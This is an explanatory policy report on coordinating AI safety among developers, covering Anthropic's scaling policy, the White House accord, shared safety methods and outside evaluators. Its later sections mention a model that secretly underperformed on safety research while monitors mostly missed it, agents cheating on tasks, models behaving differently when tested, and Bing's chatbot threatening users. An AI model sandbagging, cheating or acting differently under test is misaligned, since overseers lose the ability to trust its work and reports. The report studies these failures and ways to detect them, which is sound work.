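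According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this unconditional pledge with a conditional one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

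The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

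But Anthropic has also promised to try to keep to those measures when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, like a player in the assurance case, who will act if the others do. OpenAI's clause also depends on what rivals do, but it starts with strict safeguards and allows looser ones if a rival is careless.

A conditional policy is more believable than an unconditional promise to stop, because a company has less reason to break it. But if each developer waits until it is confident that the others are careful, all of them may stay at the lower standard even though each would accept the higher one. Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless, which can give it an excuse to loosen its own rules when that would benefit it. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful check, since outsiders could then ask for the evidence.

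The argument that a careful developer must stay in the race is harder to assess. In the two-developer example, a careful developer that drops out does leave the prize to a careless one. But every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and they can't all be right. Gan's results partly support the argument, because one developer's restraint lowers the risk, though by much less than a common rule does.

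### The White House accord

Most proposals for slowing AI development face the objection that no single company can do it without help from regulators. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested this earlier this year, according to Semafor. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the government helps by capping the risk from each company's work, as estimated by outside assessors. The group judges that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent.

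The industry's most recent collective step is much weaker than that. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Gan writes that each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the steps into law.

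The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop its models, so Gan expects the race to go on as fast as before, since each developer still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could make developers spend more on safety. If every developer in the model raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Developers would also move computing power from customers to research on stronger models. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent.

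A separate promise on speed would not hold in Gan's model either, because each company would gain by breaking it. A binding agreement could run into competition law, which usually forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Gan thinks that rules on the pace of research can be kept separate from agreements on prices or production, but does not claim that exempting such rules would be harmless.

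The audits might still help by changing developers' estimates of the danger, an effect Gan's model can't represent because all its developers agree about the danger. In the two-developer example, one developer thought the chance of disaster was 1 per cent and the other thought it was 10, so the confident one refused a tax of 3 points. If auditors persuaded it that the chance was 10 per cent, it would accept the tax. But the accord does not require the companies to publish audit results, and each company would learn mostly about its own models. Developers outside the accord, including Moonshot and the other Chinese companies, would learn nothing from the audits unless someone told them.

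## Sharing safety techniques with competitors

If an auditor persuades a developer that its models are dangerous, the developer still needs an affordable way to make them safer, and a rival may already have one. Companies and governments have sometimes given safety techniques to their competitors, partly for selfish reasons. They have done so even though theory predicts that each company will leave the research to its rivals, because a published safety method is a public good.

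### What the giver gains

One company's accident can hurt its whole industry. For this reason, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons.

The two-developer example shows when a developer gains by sharing a safety method. Suppose the worried developer accepts precautions that lower its chance of winning by 3 percentage points, and its more confident rival does not. The worried developer then finds a method that reduces the loss to 0.4 points. If it keeps the method secret, it wins 49.6 per cent of the time, and its rival's carelessness still carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster (if the worried developer is right about the danger). If it publishes the method, the rival will use it, because the rival accepts a loss of up to 0.5 points. The worried developer's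 chance of winning then rises to 50 per cent, and the danger disappears.

If the rival is equally worried, however, it takes precautions even at a penalty of 3 points. The inventor can then gain a lead of 2.6 points by keeping the method secret, and publishing would give up that lead without preventing any disaster. Sharing therefore benefits a company most when its rivals are careless, and only if the method's penalty is small enough that they will use it.

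Sharing can also turn a company's method into the industry standard. If regulators later require that method, the company's engineers will already know how to use it, while its rivals' engineers will have to learn.

### Reasons to keep a method secret

Some safety methods also improve the product, and a company has the most to lose by sharing those. Others could help attackers. For example, a collection of prompts that get past a model's safeguards is as useful for attacking the model as for fixing it. The Frontier Model Forum warns in a May 2026 brief that companies will also hold back information if sharing it with one another could oblige them to file official reports.

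American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China and cover some software and technical knowledge. Private help to a foreign company can require a licence, but published information generally falls outside the controls. A company that wants a Chinese rival to be more careful may therefore find it easier to publish a safety method than to share it privately.

Antitrust (competition) law is the most disputed obstacle. It doesn't ban joint safety work, but Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that the rules are too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. In July 2026 two senators introduced a bill to protect AI companies that share information about threats and coordinate their defences in good faith. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the bill would keep the existing bans on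 price-fixing and monopolisation. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. In September 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* described a suit claiming that the four had already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers. Agreeing on pace is legally very different from exchanging a training method, but a company sued over an agreement to slow down may become more cautious about sharing methods.

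### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo's three-point seat belt is a famous example of a company giving a safety invention to its rivals, although much of the early work was done at a power company. In the 1950s Vattenfall, Sweden's state electricity producer, asked its vehicle suppliers for belts because so many of its staff were having road accidents. The manufacturers showed little interest and argued that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then designed a diagonal belt and tested it by dropping cars containing dummies from a crane. Volvo changed its mind after a surgeon who advised Vattenfall spoke to the carmaker's new head.

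In August 1958 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin applied for a patent on a belt that held both the chest and the hips and was easy to fasten. Volvo first fitted it only to cars for its home market. When the company received its American patent in July 1962, it let other manufacturers use the design for free. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo’s seatbelt patent*, notes that Volvo had by then been using the belt for three years. Volvo gave up royalties, but it had already had a head start.

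Volvo also shared its evidence. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents and reported that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 per cent. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, the study helped persuade the United States and several other governments to require such belts. Each law put the same cost on every carmaker in that market, as the limits on car emissions later did.

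Free access to the patent did not lead to rapid use everywhere. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), records that Germany required belts in new cars only from 1974 and made drivers wear them from 1976. About 60 per cent did so until August 1984, when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks. The share then rose above 90 per cent. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the invention with saving at least a million lives. The free patent probably accounts for only a small part of that, because a royalty on a belt would have been tiny compared with the price of a car. The accident study and the laws seem to have mattered more.

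### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep your enemies safer* to explain why. Both countries gained from preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, though it might have developed them without the American designs.

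Later PALs were more complicated and more closely tied to a warhead's design. When China asked for help with them in the 1990s, the United States refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, partly with fences, surveillance equipment and training, but did not supply PALs. American law restricted the transfer, and Pakistani officials suspected an American device might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

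The giver's secrecy and the recipient's suspicion can each prevent sharing. A simple idea that a rival can build and inspect for itself avoids both problems, whereas a finished device requires trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the PAL case that regular contact between experts makes later help possible. Such contact is fragile. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but official cooperation has since lapsed, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026.

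### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the AI safety method that has spread furthest. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful.

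Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. Christiano, who led the work, wanted to show that training on expensive human judgements was practical, which many researchers doubted. Safety researchers could then move on to harder cases, where people cannot easily judge an answer. OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT and, in November 2022, released ChatGPT, which was also trained with it.

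All the leading laboratories now use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which cites statements by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In China, Alibaba described using it for its Qwen chat models in 2023, and DeepSeek trained R1 partly with models that predict human preferences. Developers have modified the method, for example by replacing some of the human judges with an AI system that follows written rules.

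Developers adopted RLHF because a language model fresh from its initial training behaves erratically and follows instructions badly, not because of any treaty or law. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF makes the model more usable as well as safer. RLHF's adoption is the best evidence that a safety method can spread because it benefits developers, since the alignment tax for this part of alignment was probably negative.

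The opposing view is that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the race. The two sides debated this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which Christiano wrote soon after ChatGPT's success. A critic estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and set off a race between Microsoft and Google, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought the easy chat interface mattered more, and that OpenAI could have achieved a similar effect by training on examples of good conversations.

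Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing on the numbers. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought forward very advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16. Both are rough intuitions, and Christiano was defending work from his own career. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users, as evidence that other training methods were a poor substitute, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

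The sooner someone else would have developed RLHF for language models, the less blame safety researchers deserve for the race, and the less credit they deserve for the method's spread. The critic's case has some force, because more than two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic also argued that, among other companies focused on advanced capabilities, only Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, had its own RLHF system. But RLHF was so useful that it was unlikely to stay unused for long, and DeepMind had already used it to train a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described two months before ChatGPT came out.

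Developers adopted the part of RLHF that improved their products, and each decided how much of the rest to use. A developer can reward a model for pleasing its users and give little weight to avoiding harm. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes RLHF as a way of adapting a model to a task, not a guarantee of safety, since the model may keep dangerous abilities from its initial training. People can still trick RLHF-trained models into giving harmful answers.

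### What AI companies share now

Developers still publish some of their methods. In August 2025 OpenAI described how it trained GPT-5 to give the most useful safe answer instead of simply answering or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that the training penalises practical detail more heavily the more dangerous it is, and rewards safer alternatives. A rival can copy the approach, but not the data or written policies OpenAI used with it.

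Governments have released free software for testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation offers Project Moonshot, which has no connection with the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A network of national safety institutes used both in a joint pilot test, which is evidence that governments use them, but there is no good public evidence that Chinese developers rely on either. Seventeen Chinese companies have, however, signed voluntary safety promises that a Chinese government think tank published in 2024.

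In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models with their own safety tests. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing than Anthropic's to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept mistakes rare but made the models less useful. Each company learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed.

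Companies exchange safety techniques most regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In March 2025 they agreed to tell one another about flaws in models, attempts to attack or steal them, and dangerous abilities. The forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, along with improved safety procedures. Members have used these to make their models safer, but the update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

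The agreement mostly covers attacks and misuse. Companies compete little on their knowledge of attackers, just as the CFC producers did not compete on the toxicity tests they pooled. They share less about how to train a model that can be trusted with long, unsupervised work, a quality that also attracts customers. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, though it planned to start exchanging information with some frontier companies outside its membership. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, described several weeks of additional safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

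### What rival countries could share

Bucknall's team examined the dangers of sharing four areas of safety work with a rival country. Joint work could make everyone's AI more powerful, help the rival more than the country that shares, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. The table summarises their analysis.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Safer way to share |
|---|---|---|---|
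| Checking claims about AI systems | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival builds in a way to cheat | Develop the method in the open and pay people to find flaws |
| Common procedures | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries push standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what all sides already know |
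| Shared tools and computers | Software for running tests, or a joint research cluster | People use the same resources to build stronger or harmful systems | Share general testing software |
| Tests of models | Measuring hacking ability | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance also improve it | Test for false or biased answers |

They judge the first two areas easier for rivals to share than the last two. RAND likewise suggests that the United States discuss procedures and incident reports with China and avoid technical matters. This is sensible advice for limiting harm, but sharing procedures does little to reduce the alignment tax. The methods that would reduce it are mostly training methods, which can also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example.

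Much knowledge of safety techniques already crosses borders through published papers. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other country, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. A government that wanted its rival to use a particular safety method could fund researchers to publish it.

### From access to adoption

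A developer may be unable to use a published method if it lacks staff who can fill in what the paper leaves out. Even an inventor can underestimate the work. OpenAI's first project to apply RLHF to language models took about two and a half times as long as Christiano, one of the method's inventors, had planned.

Some methods also need more computing power than smaller developers have. Christiano had expected two follow-up ideas, having AI systems debate each other and having them split up hard problems, to start working in fairly small models. Both ideas needed models roughly a hundred times larger.

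The method must also fit the developer's own training process. In Xie's experiments, a standard set of refusals damaged a reasoning model's accuracy far more than the same refusals in the model's own words. A company that copied the published examples might conclude that safety training reduces accuracy too much. Yoon's comparison of languages suggests that methods tested mainly in English may also work less well in a Chinese model.

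Finally, a developer needs a reason to adopt a safety technique. Vattenfall's suppliers could have bought seat belts before Bohlin designed his, and German drivers had belts in their cars for years without wearing them. RLHF gave developers an immediate reason, since users could tell within minutes that the model was better. Users would find it much harder to notice that a model had become less likely to deceive them, so a rule, a customer or a worried board would have to push developers to adopt a method that achieved only that.

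## Whether others can see that the safe option was chosen

A rule, a customer or a board can push a developer to use a safety method only if somebody can tell whether the developer uses it. A company that would slow down if its competitors did also needs a way to find out whether they have.

Suppose a customer would pay 10 more for an AI agent that never cheats on its work, and building one costs the developer an extra 6. If the customer can recognise such an agent, the careful developer gains 4. If the customer can't, and guesses that half the agents never cheat, they will pay 5 more for any agent, so the careful developer loses 1 and the careless one gains 5. If the cost fell from 6 to 3, the careful developer would gain 2, still less than the careless one. Even if the safety method were free, they would only gain the same amount.

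### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Factories had used the gas mainly to make insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although they should have been falling. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the extra gas to eastern China.

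Monitoring stations outside Asia recorded the pattern expected from falling emissions. But at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, concentrations of the banned chemical jumped whenever polluted air drifted over, and these jumps grew after 2012. Using weather data, the researchers traced the pollution mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei and their surroundings, as they explained in Dialogue Earth. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, that was 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase, which implies that global emissions rose by roughly 12,000 to 17,500 tonnes a year.

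Chinese authorities found and closed some of the illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level. The scientists had not needed anyone's permission, and even an honest official report could have missed the factories because they were illegal in China too.

The method still had limits. About six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the discovery of its source. The stations could not show which industry was responsible, but according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, earlier reports by a campaign group and the New York Times had pointed to foam makers. Nobody could locate the source of the rest of the increase, partly because the stations cover only some regions. An article in The Conversation (2019) urged governments to close this gap.

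Satellite pictures also show the large data centres used for AI development, but not whether their owners are training models to be honest or skipping that step.

### Equipment on oil tankers

After unloading, oil tankers used to fill their cargo tanks with sea water for stability. Before the next loading, crews pumped the water overboard, along with the oil that had stuck to the tank walls. International rules at first limited how much oil a ship could discharge. For many ships, the limit was one part in 15,000 of the cargo, or 10 tonnes for a ship carrying 150,000 tonnes. To prove a violation, someone had to catch the ship in the act, usually far from land.

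Later rules required equipment on large tankers. Segregated ballast tanks hold only water. Crude oil washing systems let the crew clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of sea water and keep the residue on board. Tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the segregated tanks, and newer ones needed both.

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, compared discharge limits with the equipment rule and found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule. By the early 1990s more than nine in ten tankers carried the equipment required for ships their age. The comparison is unusually clean because both rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners had strong financial reasons to break either. The shipping industry had preferred discharge limits because they were cheaper to meet, yet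 owners obeyed the more expensive equipment rule.

Inspectors could check for the equipment in any port, or while the ship was still in the shipyard. In another article, Mitchell (1994) attributes the success to rules that prevented most violations. A ship with separate ballast tanks has little oily ballast to dump, so an inspector can mostly judge compliance by checking for the tanks. Crude oil washing equipment is weaker evidence, because the crew also has to use it properly.

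Proof that an AI developer used a safety method usually doesn't show that the method worked. For example, records can show that the company trained a model on thousands of examples of honest behaviour, but the model may still deceive people in situations the examples did not cover.

### Hidden progress in a two-company race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models what happens when rivals cannot see each other's progress. Two companies each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change their choice at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until one company's system gets ahead of that knowledge, after which a disaster may strike and end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does.

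The economists compare two outcomes, racing and a shared slow pace. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only the slow pace is stable when it is high. When the danger is in between, both are stable, as in the assurance case.

The economists then add a delay *L* between when a company develops a new model and when its rival can see it. A company that breaks the shared pace can therefore run at full speed for that long before its rival responds. This builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), where *g* is the shared pace as a fraction of full speed. If *L* is six months and the shared pace is half of full speed, the lead is equivalent to three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it does not catch up. If *L* is too long, a company gains by breaking the pace.

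The table gives the longest delay that still allows a slow pace, for one set of invented numbers. Safety advances at half of full speed. A year of full-speed work multiplies a company's own profit by about 7 and divides its rival's by nearly as much, so if both race, each company's profit grows about 10 per cent a year. Both discount future profits at 20 per cent a year.

| Chance of disaster in a year, once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which a slow pace can hold |
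|---|---|
| under 5% | none |
| 10% | 4 months |
| 18% | 10 months |
| 33% | 20 months |
| over 63% | any |

The lengths of the delays depend on the invented numbers, but in general the delay matters most when the danger is moderate. A company that expects a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year will hold back only if it can see its rival's work within months, while one that thinks the chance is 2 per cent would race even if it could see everything.

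Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through evaluators who work on their premises. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's positions, but teams in their model choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can react to each other, so each has something to lose if it is caught racing. Even so, seeing a rival's progress does not guarantee restraint. In the model with hidden progress, mutual racing is stable however long or short the delay before companies see each other's progress.

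Gan considers the extreme case of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes its findings about building stronger models. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Gan notes that real releases come late, omit some research and also reach foreign rivals.

### Reports and the people who check them

Several AI companies publish safety reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed by how much alarming information Anthropic had volunteered in August, assuming the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

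METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, could partly check that assumption because it read the private version. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but it would have left a rival or a regulator more confident than Anthropic was that the factor was below 2.

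Since October, six METR researchers have had closer access to Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

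METR's first large assessment under this kind of access showed how much even narrow categories can cover. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

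A weakness in Fudenberg and Koh's remedy is that rivals need to know how fast a company is moving, but the best evidence of its speed may also show them how to go faster. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a verdict and keeping the evidence private. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and METR says that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations.

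### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
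| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including what existing monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors will see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, such as OpenAI's unpublished tests of its models' alignment. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the full findings go to a safety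 committee of the OpenAI foundation's board.

Transluce will be able to look at an unreleased model, but the public will hear only about released ones. This restriction matters because problems can arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development.

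Evaluators also have trouble using what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its own.

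Assessors inside a company are well placed to establish that it used a method, because they can compare training records and monitoring logs with the company's public account. Establishing that the method worked is harder, because they have a few weeks or months and must choose which failures to look for. Rivals face another difficulty when the terms of access differ between companies. If METR can see more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, a clean report on one is not equivalent to a clean report on the other. METR's earlier exercise, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was better in this respect because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in the same period.

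### Checks that need no invitation

Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate the most general models itself or through appointed experts. The Commission can demand access without negotiating for it, which can extend to source code, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU. It could therefore check both whether a company followed its own safety procedures and how its model behaves.

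The Commission's power is strongest for models already on the market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, which is the stage Apollo worries about, so the Commission might be unable to act on an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan compared how often AI agents cheat and found rates ranging from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs.

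Tests of this kind record what an agent does, whatever its developer says about it, and they are the closest evidence outsiders have to the measurements at Gosan and Hateruma. The results don't show which safety methods the developers used, but a customer choosing an agent may not care. The customer in the example, who could not tell honest agents from dishonest ones, now has some basis for paying more for an honest one.

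A gas drifts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A developer that knows the tasks can also train for them. Testers therefore have to keep changing the tasks, and even then a low score applies only to the kinds of cheating those tasks cover.

### When the developer does not know

The owners of illegal CFC-11 plants knew what they were making, but AI developers may try in good faith to choose the safe option and not know that they have failed.

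In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. An open refusal would have done less harm, because the company would have known that the work had not been done.

Developers increasingly rely on AI agents to find and test safety methods, which is one reason the alignment tax has been falling. If an agent secretly underperforms on this work, a good method may look like a failure, and the company may overestimate the tax. Rivals, customers and regulators could not correct that mistake by reading the company's reports, because the company itself would believe them.

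An assessor who reads only the monitor alerts in a company's records will miss whatever the monitors missed. METR's assignment at OpenAI allows for this, since it covers failures that existing tests and monitors may have overlooked and lets METR run its own experiments.

One way to look for hidden underperformance is to give a model the same kind of work under two descriptions, only one of which presents it as safety research, and compare the results. Outsiders can run this test on any model on sale, without seeing its training or its reasoning. They cannot run it on a model that a company uses only internally, and a company may use its newest model for its own research long before releasing it.
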